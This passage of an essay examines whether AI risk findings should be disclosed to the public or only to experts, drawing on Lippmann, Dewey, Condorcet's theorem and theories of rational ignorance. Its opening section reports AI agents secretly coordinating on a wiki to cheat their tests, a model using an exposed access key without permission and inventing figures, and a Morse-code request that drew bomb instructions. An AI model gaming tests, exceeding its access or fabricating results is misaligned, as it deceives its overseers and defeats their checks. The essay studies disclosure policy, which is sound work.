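# Should AI risk findings go to the public or only to experts? The technocratic objection and the democratic replies

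## What the objection says about AI risk findings

When an AI developer or an outside evaluator finds that an AI system may be dangerous, someone has to decide whether to tell a regulator, a few vetted specialists, or the public. People disagreed about what ordinary citizens can do with expert knowledge long before AI. The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted in the 1920s that they could do much with it, and the philosopher John Dewey answered him. The technocratic objection applies this kind of doubt to AI. It holds that citizens cannot use technical evidence about the dangers of AI, so developers and evaluators should give that evidence to regulators and specialists instead of publishing it. Technocracy is decision-making by people chosen for their technical expertise.

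A case from September 2026 shows how many separate audiences an AI risk finding can have. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had taken over a largely dormant German wiki and used it for about two months to swap tips on cheating in the tests that OpenAI was running on them. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when. Two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had earlier asked the company about such incidents, and Ryan said it refused to answer. The general public learned of the episode from Reuters. OpenAI then conceded in a statement that its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for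 reporting such behaviour (The Business Times, *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki*, 2026).

### What counts as a finding

An AI risk finding is a result about how dangerous an AI system is or may become. There are four main kinds:

- Capability tests measure what a system can do. For its GPT-5 model, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to assess, among other things, offensive cybersecurity and the planning of laboratory work.
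- Propensity tests measure what a system tends to do, which may be much less than it could. Anthropic ran OpenAI's public models through long simulated conversations about high-stakes situations to see how they would behave.
- Incident reports describe something that a system did in use or in testing, near misses included. In one case that Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* recounts, a model looking up earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, still failed to find the figures, and made them up.
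- Risk assessments give a company's own overall judgement of the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to inform government if it judges that a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

Some relevant knowledge never reaches a formal document. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources for the claim that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models.

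Restricted disclosure means giving a finding only to regulators, contracted evaluators or vetted specialists. Public disclosure means publishing it so that anyone can read it, with or without redactions. Disclosure can range from secrecy to full publication, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside assessors who work inside AI companies, lists four levels: no public information, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. A company can also combine public and restricted disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a public report with some sensitive details removed and a fuller one for evaluators or regulators.

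### The argument step by step

Put as an argument with premises, the objection runs as follows:

1. Acting well on an AI risk finding takes technical understanding.
2. Most citizens lack that understanding and cannot reasonably acquire it.
3. Publishing a finding to people who cannot use it does little good and some harm.
4. Experts and regulators can use the finding for the public's benefit.

Therefore, developers and evaluators should give AI risk findings to experts and regulators, and not to the public.

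Current writers on AI governance defend parts of the technocratic objection without accepting its whole conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) holds that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and "require expert interpretation", but it would still have auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted versions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) would send safety reports to government bodies, other developers and independent domain experts, chosen partly for their technical competence and their ability to keep secrets. It does not include the general public among the recipients, but it does not argue for keeping the public in ignorance either.

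The first premise has considerable support. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. One system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and nobody noticed until after its release. A specialist is less likely than other readers to mistake "the model refused every request in the test" for "the model is safe." Still, "acting well" covers very different actions. Repairing a model's safeguards takes an engineer, but a rough and accurate idea of what went wrong may be enough for someone deciding whether to let a child use the product or whether to support a candidate who wants stricter testing.

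The fourth premise is a reason to inform governments. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues forcefully that without mandatory reports of capabilities and incidents, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. But a finding can go to both a regulator and the public. The phrase "and not to the public" in the conclusion therefore depends entirely on the third premise, specifically its claim of harm, since a publication that merely does no good has little downside. Experts also won't necessarily do everything they can with a finding. *The Closing Window* concedes that the study of how AI could cause catastrophe is at an early stage and that standard tests often miss important capabilities.

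Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that information should go wherever it will do the most good, which not everyone accepts. After the report about employees' fears appeared, Casar said that the American people "deserve to hear directly from these employees", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. He was asserting that the public is entitled to be told, and people do not obviously lose that entitlement because they would struggle with the technical details.

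### Five claims about what people cannot do

Someone who says that the public cannot use AI risk findings may mean any of five things, which require different evidence and support different policies.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it | Policy it would support |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot understand the finding | Tests of what readers grasp after a clear explanation | Plainer summaries, or expert interpretation where these fail |
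| People will not learn about it | Surveys of what people know, and of whether they learn more when their choice counts for more | Information that takes less effort to find and absorb |
| People misjudge danger | Comparison of lay and expert estimates with later events | Risk decisions by bodies shielded from public opinion |
| People cannot act on it | Studies of whether publication changed what companies or governments did | New powers for citizens, or delivery to someone who already has power |
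| The knowledge will do harm | Analysis of what an attacker would gain, or of false alarms after past disclosures | Redaction or withholding of the harmful part |

It is easy to confuse people who can't understand an issue with people who haven't learned about it, because both give the same blank answers in a survey. The usual explanation for not learning is rational ignorance: one person's vote is so unlikely to change the outcome that studying the issue isn't worth the effort. This applies equally to clever people, so a surgeon who could master a capability report in a weekend may still reasonably choose not to study it.

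Misjudgement is a separate problem, and better information may not fix it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry cites evidence that citizens often engage in motivated reasoning, unconsciously aiming to confirm their political identities rather than to reach correct judgements. If people read AI risk findings this way, a shorter and clearer summary would reach more of them but would not make their conclusions any sounder.

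The claim that people cannot act has little to do with expertise. A machine learning professor who holds no office and owns no shares may be as powerless as her neighbour. Ryan and Casar were in the opposite position in September 2026. They sat in the legislature that writes the law but lacked the information.

The last claim, harm, is the only one of the five that directly supports keeping a finding from the public. Part of it concerns information hazards, which are risks that arise because true information spreads, for example by helping someone cause damage. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot understand, because a reader who cannot follow such a method cannot misuse it. The two claims are compatible only if they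 concern different readers, most of whom cannot follow the method and a few of whom are both skilled and malicious. In that case, the decision about what to withhold should depend on which passages would help those few, not on what the average citizen understands. An account of the German wiki can leave out the tips and still report that AI agents were swapping advice on how to cheat.

Publication might also do harm by causing needless alarm or false reassurance. This worry extends the claim about misjudgement, so it needs the same kind of evidence. Redaction would not reduce this risk and could increase it by removing context that a careful reader needs.

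### Four meanings of "the public"

The objection most naturally brings to mind an individual reader who is alone with a technical report and has little time and no training. The first two premises are often true of this reader, but that does not mean they are true of the public in its other senses.

An electorate can do better than its average member. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about voters who choose between two options, one of them correct. Suppose that each voter is more likely than not to identify the correct option, votes sincerely, and judges independently of the rest. Then the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters who each have a 51 per cent chance of being right, the expected number of correct votes is 5,100 and the standard deviation is about 50. For the majority to be wrong, the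 count would have to fall two standard deviations below its average, so the majority is right about 97.7 per cent of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97 per cent, which is too high.)

By the same arithmetic, if each voter has only a 49 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a large electorate will almost always be wrong. The scattered errors of people who know little may therefore cancel out, but a shared tendency to misjudge danger will not. Critics of the theorem add that its assumption of independence fails because real voters influence one another and some social groups lack information that others have. Electorates also seldom vote on a risk finding itself. They elect representatives, who may or may not take it up, as Ryan promised to do through hearings if his party won the House.

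Organised groups rely on intermediaries, meaning journalists, campaign groups, scientists, insurers or legislators who interpret technical information and act on it for others. After the wiki story broke, Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog organisation called the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that existing US transparency laws would not cover such events and that legislators should extend them. People could follow his point without reading an agent's logs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites an older example from mining, where injuries fell after US operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings. If the disclosure did cause the fall, it is unlikely to have done so by improving the average citizen's grasp of mine safety, because few lay people read financial filings.

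However, intermediaries need access to findings to interpret them. When only a regulator receives a finding, journalists have to work from leaks, as Mills did, and readers cannot check what the unnamed sources say.

A minipublic is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Its members have time, access to experts and a reason to pay attention, so the claim that people will not learn is much weaker when applied to them. If they do well, that is evidence that lay people can understand a finding under good conditions, but not that millions of newspaper readers will. Minipublics also complicate the choice between publication and restriction, because a government could show a confidential finding to thirty randomly chosen citizens and act on their advice without publishing the finding.

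### Being informed and deciding

Much of the philosophical literature on expertise and democracy concerns who should decide, not who should know. Epistocracy is a political system that gives more power to citizens with more political knowledge. The standard example is John Stuart Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated. Epistocracy differs from technocracy because a politically well-informed voter may have no technical skill. Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions are legitimate when they can be justified to citizens through public reasoning. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a related idea, that good decisions come partly from public debate and not only from adding up preferences. Participatory democracy also requires that people affected by a decision take a direct part in making it.

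Estlund argues against rule by the knowledgeable in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority over everyone else. He calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", where it is accurate, is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that expertise can be a ground of legitimate authority, but that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise does not exist. AI risk may well be one of those issues if the science of testing AI systems is as immature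 as the *Singapore Consensus* describes.

None of this settles who should receive a finding. Someone who wants a specialist agency to make every decision about dangerous models can still want the agency's evidence published so that outsiders can catch its errors. Someone convinced by Estlund has a reason to deny experts the final say, but needs a further argument for making every test result public. Restricted disclosure in an ordinary democracy is awkward for the technocrat, because voters still choose the legislators who write AI law but must do so without the findings.

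When OpenAI published further incident reports, it wrote that decisions about the course of AI development should rest on evidence that outsiders can "examine for themselves", Engadget reported. The statement leaves open whether those outsiders are a few dozen regulators and contracted evaluators or everyone, and whether either group should have a vote on what happens next.

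## Lippmann and Dewey on what citizens can do with expert knowledge

Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) opens its argument about citizens with an island that had no telegraph cable and saw the British mail steamer once every sixty days. In mid-September 1914, the steamer brought the island's English, French and German residents word that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks. All that time they had behaved as friends. Other Europeans had also trusted an outdated picture of Europe, though only for days or hours, and had kept making goods that they would not be able to ship.

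People cannot observe most of the world that affects them, so they respond to a picture of it, which Lippmann calls a pseudo-environment, but their actions take effect in the real world. A false picture may last a long time if it produces only thoughts and feelings, but once somebody acts on it, the results tend to contradict it. His example is Miss Sherwin, a character from Sinclair Lewis's novel *Main Street*, who tries to follow the war in France from a small American town. She cannot imagine three million soldiers, so she pictures the French general Joffre and the German Kaiser fighting a duel. Professionals cannot imagine that many soldiers either, so they think of two hundred divisions, which is also a simplification, but they have maps. Someone who reads that an AI system "escaped" from a test is in much the same position as Miss Sherwin.

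Officials form such images too. Lippmann mentions a US attorney general who, after a bomb exploded on his doorstep, read revolutionary literature until he was convinced that a revolution would begin on 1 May 1920. People also bring ready-made categories to whatever they see or read. Lippmann called these stereotypes, after the metal plates that printers used to print the same page many times. On reading that an AI system deceived its testers, an engineer who has spent ten years fixing software may see one more bug, while a reader raised on science fiction may see the start of a familiar plot.

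Lippmann (1925), in *The Phantom Public*, added that people have very little time. He followed public affairs for a living and still could not keep up with what democratic theory expected of him, and he had not met anyone who could, "from a President of the United States to a professor of political science". One civics textbook covered twelve problems of city government in eleven pages without suggesting how a voter could follow them all while earning a living and raising children. He thought schools could not solve this because new problems appear faster than teachers can learn about them. Later research on voter ignorance uses surveys to measure the same shortage.

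Lippmann's remedy in 1922 was to organise knowledge for the people who make decisions. He proposed that each department of the US federal government have an intelligence bureau, staffed by researchers with secure posts and a right to see the department's records. The researchers would establish facts and stay out of policy, because wanting a particular decision makes a researcher less reliable about the facts. The bureaus would mainly serve administrators and Congress. Citizens would benefit indirectly, because they could insist that the parties to a dispute submit it to this kind of expert examination before asking the public to take sides.

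These bureaus closely resemble the specialists who would receive AI risk findings under the technocratic objection. Lippmann's remarks on publication, written three years later, fit that objection less well.

### Agents and bystanders

*The Phantom Public* divides people into agents and bystanders according to their role in a particular affair. Agents act directly, for example by running the railway, negotiating the wage or designing the product. Bystanders can only influence what agents do, by voting, praising, blaming, buying or boycotting. Everyone is an agent in a few matters and a bystander in nearly all the rest, so the public has no fixed membership. For Lippmann, it is just whoever takes an interest in an affair and can affect it only by supporting or opposing the agents.

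Lippmann attributes the agent's advantage to daily work in an affair, not to greater intelligence. The understanding gained this way does not carry over to other subjects, and he remarks that excellent car manufacturers and scientists often talk nonsense about politics. By the same reasoning, a machine learning researcher is a bystander to the safety decisions of a company where she does not work. She would follow the published test results better than her neighbours, but she would not know what the company's managers had argued about or which tests they had dropped.

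Chapter XIII lists what is "not for the public". With an AI case added to each item, the list runs as follows:

- Executive action. Bystanders cannot withdraw a dangerous model. They can only back someone who is able to.
- The intrinsic merits of a question, such as whether the model is in fact safe.
- Anticipating, analysing and solving a problem. Bystanders will not foresee a new way of misusing the model or devise the safeguard against it.
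- The specific, technical criteria that handling the problem requires, such as how high a score on a hacking test is too high.

Bystanders are left to judge, from a small sample of outward behaviour, whether the agents are following a settled rule or doing as they please.

Lippmann saw no reason to think that adding many people's ignorance together would steadily direct public affairs. Condorcet's theorem does not refute him, since it covers only a choice between two options, and Lippmann agreed that a public can say yes or no to a proposal. He doubted that the public could notice the problem and draw up the options before the vote, or carry one out afterward.

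Lippmann nonetheless supported publication. He observed that almost nobody read the accounts railways published except a few executives, bankers, regulators and shippers' representatives. Everyone else sensibly ignored them. He still called the need for "uninterrupted publicity" indisputable, and warned only against imagining that its purpose was to inform every voter. A person can therefore accept all that he says about ignorant voters and still want AI companies to publish their test results for the insurers, customers and rival engineers who would read them. A report sent only to a regulator would not reach most of the readers in his railway example.

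### Judging without understanding

Bystanders who cannot assess the merits of a dispute need signs that are easy to recognise but still relevant to who deserves their support. Lippmann proposes several, which he calls tentative. Each depends on somebody making certain facts public, though he does not list those facts in one place.

| Test | What a bystander looks for | What has to be public |
|---|---|---|
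| Open debate | Which speakers have a private stake in the outcome | Who is arguing, on whose behalf, and how their opponents answer |
| Assent | Whether the people who must live under a rule have accepted it | The rule, the protests against it, and whom the protesters speak for |
| Conformity | Whether people break the rule often | A count of breaches |
| Inquiry | Which party is least willing to have its whole claim examined and to accept the result | The claim, the request for an examination, the reply, and what followed |
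| Clarification, amendment and notice | Whether a proposed rule comes with a procedure for interpreting it, changing it by consent and giving warning of changes | The text of the proposal |

Very little in the right-hand column is technical. A bystander can apply the test of inquiry without seeing any test scores, and nothing it requires would help an attacker. But to apply the test of conformity to a developer's own safety rules, the public would have to know how often the developer's staff or systems break them, which incident reports record. Frequent violations would show only that the rule is defective. Lippmann does not think bystanders can tell whether the fault lies in a bad rule, a neglected interest or weak enforcement.

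Lippmann valued the test of inquiry most. He meant it for confused disputes in which the facts are obscure, no precedent exists and each side claims to act for the good of humanity. Arguments about advanced AI fit this description fairly well.

In an invented case, a developer announces that its new model is safe to release. Several outside scientists doubt this and ask to examine the model, but the developer refuses to let anyone outside the company do so. A bystander who has never heard of a capability test can begin by asking whether the developer has proposed another reviewer. The developer may have a fair objection to a particular reviewer, who might work for a competitor or be careless with secrets, and Lippmann allows for this: "He may impugn a particular tribunal. But he must at least propose another." This developer has proposed nobody, so it fails Lippmann's test.

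Suppose the company gives way and invites a reviewer to spend three days testing how the model answers questions about chemistry. The company announced that the model was safe, without limiting that claim to chemistry, so it has submitted only part of the claim to review. Or suppose it allows a full review but reserves the right to release the model whatever the reviewer finds. Then it has not agreed to accept the result. To notice either evasion, the public needs to know the scope of the review and the terms on which the company agreed to it, not just that a review took place.

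Lippmann treats a party's willingness to face an inquiry as a clue to its sincerity and confidence, and tells the public to give its initial support to the side that accepts one. Here, the public would support the scientists' request without concluding that they are right, because failing the test does not show that the model is dangerous.

Lippmann's test of assent also applies. When someone breaks or replaces a rule without asking the people concerned, he wants the public to ask why. He accepts an emergency as an excuse, but not "I knew best." A developer might say it had no time to consult because a competitor was about to release a similar model. Lippmann gives bystanders no way to tell a real emergency from a commercial deadline, and in a fast-moving industry a company could claim an emergency every few months.

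For Lippmann, secrecy alone doesn't count against the developer. He is content to believe a statesman who says that disclosing everything would be unsafe, provided that he trusts the man at all. "There is nothing misleading in a frank refusal to tell," he writes. The harm comes from pretending to have told everything. By this standard, a safety report can have gaps if each is marked and explained, but a summary can't leave out an incident without saying so. Because Lippmann's tolerance of secrecy depends on trust, a company that has lost the public's trust cannot rely on it.

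### Where the tests run out

The public learns something from the test of inquiry only when a party refuses it. If the developer accepts a full review and the reviewers return a mixed verdict, every party has behaved well and the public has no outward signs left to judge by. Lippmann admits this, and adds that sincerity does not prove intelligence. He also accepts that such tests will never settle many public affairs. In those cases he thinks bystanders should stay neutral, because their intervention is more likely to be a nuisance than a benefit.

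Lippmann's scheme also depends on someone raising the alarm. In his account, public opinion does not challenge even absolute power as long as that power provokes no crisis: "Somebody must challenge arbitrary power first." Someone willing to object must therefore know about the finding, even if the public does not read it. If only the developer and a discreet regulator have seen a worrying result, there may be no protest, request for an inquiry or refusal of one for the public to notice. Restricted disclosure could therefore disable the tests that were supposed to let the public do without technical knowledge.

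Timing is a harder problem for AI. Lippmann assumes that the public arrives late, in the middle of the third act, and leaves before the end. That may be tolerable in a railway strike, where a month of disruption draws attention and the two sides can still settle. But if a harm arrives suddenly or cannot be undone, the reserve force he describes would mobilise too late to help. *The Phantom Public* does not address this problem, which gives some support to people who want a specialist body watching all the time.

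### Distrust of the centre

Lippmann was wary of that solution too. Near the end of the book he discusses what he calls absentee rulers. As industry and trade spread, governments and large organisations moved decisions to central offices, where officials were remote from both the people they governed and the facts. He recalls a French minister of education who boasted that, because it was three o'clock, every third-grade pupil in France was composing a Latin verse. Lippmann argues that the wider a rule's reach, the less it can take account of particular circumstances and the less it rests on real consent.

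Lippmann thinks officials share the ignorance of bystanders to some degree. An official understands a problem better than a newspaper reader and is better able to act, but is still "fundamentally external" to it. Officials should therefore help the parties reach a settlement rather than impose one. When they impose their own will, he says, government becomes heavy-handed and even predatory. This makes it harder to cite him in favour of giving AI risk findings only to a national regulator. The regulator would be the kind of distant authority he feared, and the public would have lost the means of checking it.

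His alternative was to break large conflicts into many small ones. He did not think a whole people acting through a central government could tame capitalism as a whole. Different groups meet the power of business in different places, and each should have enough power to resist it there, "in every factory, in every office, in every market". A similar approach is conceivable for part of what AI does. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system without seeing its error rates, and a union can bargain over software that monitors its members. The approach works much less well for a risk spread thinly over everyone. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, no particular group is in a position to negotiate with the developer.

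Lippmann also says that democratic methods cannot be used where danger calls for swift and concerted action, and that even a war for democracy cannot be fought democratically. A technocrat who believes that advanced AI is this kind of emergency could claim his support. But Lippmann then argues that people give up democratic control in calmer times too, because national defence and the power of large industry frightened them into setting up new powers "just as vast and just as uncontrolled". He meant this as a warning, and AI raises both fears at once.

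### Dewey's public

Dewey (1927), in *The Public and Its Problems*, accepted most of this diagnosis. He thought the public was "lost", or at least bewildered, and like Lippmann he mocked the idea of an "omnicompetent" citizen fit to judge every policy. In a note, he acknowledged that he owed ideas throughout his discussion to both of Lippmann's books, even where his conclusions differed.

Lippmann defines a public by what its members can do, whereas Dewey defines it by what happens to them. For Dewey, the indirect consequences of an action are those that fall on people who take no part in it. A public consists of everyone whom such consequences affect so much that the consequences seem to need systematic control, and it appoints officials to look after its interests. A conversation between two merchants is private if it affects only them, but it becomes a public matter if they are planning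 to monopolise a market, even if they talk in secret. Dewey's historical example is the blood feud, in which an injury was once a matter between two parties, but their relatives joined in and the killing could go on for generations, until the people caught up in it took steps to contain such quarrels.

On this definition, a developer and a business customer who sign a contract may create a public without knowing it. If a thief later uses the model to break into a clinic's records, the patients belong to that public, even if they have never heard of either company. They cannot look after their interests until they learn what has affected them and where it came from, so Dewey writes that there can be "no public without full publicity" about the consequences that concern it. Lippmann's tests use outward signs of good or bad conduct, but Dewey wants the consequences themselves made known, including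 embarrassing ones. Instructions for attacking a clinic are not themselves a consequence, so his principle does not obviously require a company to publish them.

Dewey also distinguished finding something out from knowing it. An acquaintance with little schooling had once told him that certain things would some day be "not only found out, but they will be known". He took the remark seriously, arguing that social facts a specialist has discovered and filed away are not yet knowledge in the full sense, because people cannot act on them together and few can test them.

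### Experts and the shoe that pinches

Dewey states the case for rule by experts fairly, and at times more vividly than its supporters do. In his version, its advocates argue that sanitation, housing, transport, taxation and city planning are as much technical matters as the design of an engine, and that counting votes is irrelevant to them. He then gives several replies.

One of Dewey's replies is that the argument for expert rule undermines itself. If ordinary people are as ignorant, fickle and prejudiced as it assumes, they will not submit quietly to government by intellectuals. The experts would then need a powerful ally. If they sided with big economic interests, they would become tools of those interests, and if they sided with the masses, they would have to share power after all. This prediction about politics may not hold for a narrow field, since people accept expert control of things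 like aircraft design without much resentment. It has more force in AI, where the companies employ many of the specialists a regulator would rely on.

Dewey also points out that expertise is easiest to acquire in carrying out a policy, which assumes that someone has already settled on a good one. An expert may know how to reduce a risk without knowing how much of a benefit people should give up to reduce it.

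Dewey's best-known reply is that as experts become a separate class, they lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. The man who wears the shoe, he says, knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. Elections are crude, but they force some discussion, which reveals troubles that administrators would otherwise miss. Without that discussion, he expected any government by experts to become an oligarchy run for the benefit of a few.

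Dewey's comparison of citizens to people who know where their shoes pinch suits some AI risks better than others. Parents may notice that a chatbot has made a child withdrawn long before any evaluator thinks of testing for it, and later participatory democrats have gathered many cases in which lay people noticed what specialists had overlooked. But nobody has felt the effects of a dangerous capability that has not yet been used, so everyday experience gives people no special insight into whether next year's model could design a weapon. Even then, people know what they value and which losses they would find unbearable, and an evaluator cannot learn that from a test result. Dewey's argument therefore gives the public a smaller part in detecting future dangers than in judging present ones, but more than a negligible part in deciding what to do about either.

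Dewey leaves research to experts, who should discover the facts and make them known. In his view, most people need only the ability to judge what those facts mean for their common concerns. Suppose evaluators find that a model could guide an untrained person through most of the steps of making a poison. Chemists are needed to establish this, but people who aren't chemists can see that it matters to a school thinking of giving the model to its pupils, and can ask why the company wants to sell it to schools at all.

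Dewey's division of labour between experts and citizens is not always clean, because judging what a finding means requires some sense of how certain it is. A citizen who takes one failed test as proof of disaster, or one successful test as proof of safety, will misjudge the consequences even if their values are sound. The division can work only if experts report their uncertainty in a form that the public can use, and the public takes it into account.

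Dewey thought that nobody could yet say how well the existing intelligence of the masses would cope with good information, because inquiry and publicity had not yet replaced secrecy and propaganda. He was sure, though, that it would then go further than it did in 1927. He reasoned that intelligence depends heavily on the tools and ideas that a society makes available, so that an ordinary mechanic can talk about ohms and amperes as Isaac Newton could not. This example proves less than he needed, because a mechanic who misunderstands electricity soon finds out when the motor does not start, whereas a voter who misunderstands a risk report may never find out. Lippmann had made the same point about distant events, in which error takes a long time to show.

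### Can a scattered public organise itself?

Dewey thought the public still existed but was divided into too many publics, scattered and overlapping, whose members did not recognise one another. His example was American farmers. During the First World War demand for food soared, politicians urged farmers to grow more, and farmers borrowed on the strength of high prices. After the war their European customers could not pay, prices fell, and the farmers still owed their mortgages. They suffered the consequences but could not trace them to their causes. Dewey says such consequences are "felt rather than perceived", and people who cannot see what is affecting them cannot organise to control it.

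As a remedy, Dewey proposed that social research be free, continuous, and close enough to events to appear in the daily press. He wanted writers and artists to present the results in ways that move people, since a newspaper that read like an academic quarterly would have few readers. He also wanted people to discuss the results face to face in their local communities, because he thought print alone leaves a public only partly formed.

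Dewey says he will not try to explain how any of this would come about. He offers conditions that a democratic public needs to organise itself, and does not claim they are enough. Even this limited argument contains a circle. He says that people with money at stake will tamper with public opinion for as long as the public has not "located and identified itself". But the public cannot locate itself until it has honest information, which the tampering prevents. Someone outside the circle would have to break it, and Dewey does not say who.

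Dewey's appeal to local community adds to the difficulty. He thinks the public cannot solve its main problem unless local life revives, yet he describes how industry, mobility and cheap entertainment had been wearing it down. He notes a few signs to the contrary but declines to predict the outcome. The people affected by an AI model may also live on several continents and have nothing else in common. A neighbourhood meeting can discuss a finding about such a model, but the neighbours are only a tiny part of the public it affects.

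Dewey also makes a more practical suggestion, though only in passing. He says the results of serious social research would have "some regulative effect" just by existing and being accessible, even if hardly anybody read them. This is close to Lippmann's remark about railway accounts. It requires only a few readers with a reason to look and a way to make themselves heard, rather than a revived neighbourhood or a well-informed majority.

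### How an exchange became a debate

Students now usually meet the two men as opponents in the "Lippmann–Dewey debate". That picture comes largely from the American communication scholar James Carey, who in the 1980s contrasted Lippmann's public, an audience that receives information from experts, with Dewey's, which comes to life in conversation. Both men's writing gives this contrast some support. Lippmann wrote that the public must be put in its place so that others could live free of the roar of "a bewildered herd", and Dewey ended his book by praising talk over print: "Vision is a spectator; hearing is a participator."

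Michael Schudson (2008), in *The "Lippmann–Dewey Debate" and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, objected that later scholars had largely made up the debate. On his reading, Lippmann wanted experts to advise the people who govern and never proposed that experts should govern. The books of the 1920s mostly support Schudson. Dewey presents himself as building on Lippmann, and the rule by intellectuals that he attacks is not Lippmann's proposal in *The Phantom Public*. Lippmann there leaves most decisions to the parties directly involved and scorns critics of democracy who believe in a "congenital difference between the masterful few and the ignorant many".

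Lippmann quarreled publicly with the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman, a leading promoter of intelligence tests. Popular writers had concluded from the US Army's wartime tests that the average American adult had a mental age of about fourteen. In a series of articles in *The New Republic* in 1922, Lippmann argued that an average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult, and that the testers had not shown that their tests measured anything inborn. Terman ridiculed him in reply. Tom Arnold-Forster (2019), in *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann–Terman Controversy*, uses the episode to correct the picture of Lippmann as a technocrat, since it shows him treating the authority of experts as a political problem. The episode is also hard to reconcile with the rules that Lippmann drew up three years later, because he was an outsider to psychology who judged a technical claim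 on its merits in a magazine for general readers.

### What they dispute

Lippmann and Dewey both leave investigation to experts, want the results published and reject the idea that a voter can master every issue. They disagree about what bystanders should do when nobody has misbehaved. Suppose a developer has accepted a full outside review, and the reviewers report that its model would save many doctors time but also give some help to a skilled attacker. They cannot agree how much help. Lippmann would tell the public to keep an open mind and wait, because the matter can only be settled on its merits, which bystanders are in no position to judge. Dewey thinks the public's work begins at this point. Patients who would gain from the model and people whom an attack would hurt have to say how the finding affects their lives, because the reviewers cannot say it for them.

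Lippmann and Dewey also disagree about whether the public's limits can change. Lippmann thinks that outsiders lack an insider's knowledge because of their position, and that no education or publicity can supply it during a crisis. Dewey thinks that people have judged badly in part because others have kept the facts from them. Testing how well ordinary people judge when they have good information and enough time could settle part of this disagreement. It could not settle all of it, because Lippmann could reply that voters will never have that much time in ordinary life.

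Lippmann and Dewey also disagree about whether bystanders share an interest in the outcome. Lippmann recognises only one common interest, which is that everybody should follow settled rules. He thinks anyone who asks what the rules should be has entered a contest between private interests. Dewey believes that people acquire a common interest when they see that the same distant actions affect them all. Lippmann's position is harder to maintain for AI than it was for railways, because he held that a new rule needs some degree of approval from all who must live under it. If a company's decision to release a model exposes millions of people to a serious risk, it is hard to see why they should count as bystanders to that decision. As parties to it, they would have a claim to know what the company knows about the danger.

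## Epistocracy and the argument from political ignorance

Lippmann thought that voters had too little time to follow public affairs. Later economists and legal scholars added that voters have too little to gain from trying. The philosopher Jason Brennan went further and concluded that people who know too little about politics should lose the right to vote. Although these writers write about elections, they offer the best modern evidence that the public would make poor use of technical findings.

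### Too little reason to learn

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, is a leading defender of the theory of rational ignorance. In *Knowledge about Ignorance*, Somin (2006) argued that it can often be rational to vote and still irrational to become well informed. He was replying to the objection that if one vote matters too little to justify studying, it also matters too little to justify voting, yet millions of people vote.

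To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a voter has one chance in ten million of deciding an election, and the better candidate would bring a benefit worth one dollar to each of 300 million people. If she cares about all of them, a vote certain to go to the better candidate is worth 30 dollars to her. But she has a 75 per cent chance of picking the better candidate and a 25 per cent chance of picking the worse one, so her vote is worth half that, or 15 dollars. That might justify half an hour in a queue. Fifty hours of study that made her certain would add another 15 dollars, or 30 cents an hour, so she has good reason not to study even though she is neither selfish nor stupid.

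The surveys behind this argument consist mostly of simple factual questions. In the 2000 National Election Study, Americans were asked 31 "quite basic" questions, such as which party controlled the House of Representatives. Somin, quoted in Benzinga, wrote that the average score was low and obscured a large group who knew almost nothing. He also reviewed surveys going back to the 1950s and found, as the magazine Reason reported, that "a relatively stable level of extreme ignorance has persisted" despite rising education.

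A low score does not prove that someone votes badly. Brennan himself gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates and would fail the survey, but may still vote well because she follows the advice of a sister whose judgement she has good reason to trust.

Some critics think that most political ignorance is inadvertent, because people cannot weigh the value of information they have never heard of. Caplan, in *Reply to My Critics*, answered that people often have a rough idea of what they are missing. Most people don't fall for the first spam email they receive, because even those who have never heard of spam know about fraud or tricks. The effect of publishing AI risk findings depends on which kind of ignorance voters have. A front-page story might inform voters who don't know that AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, but another report will change little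 if voters already know this and have decided that the details aren't worth their time.

### When errors do not cancel

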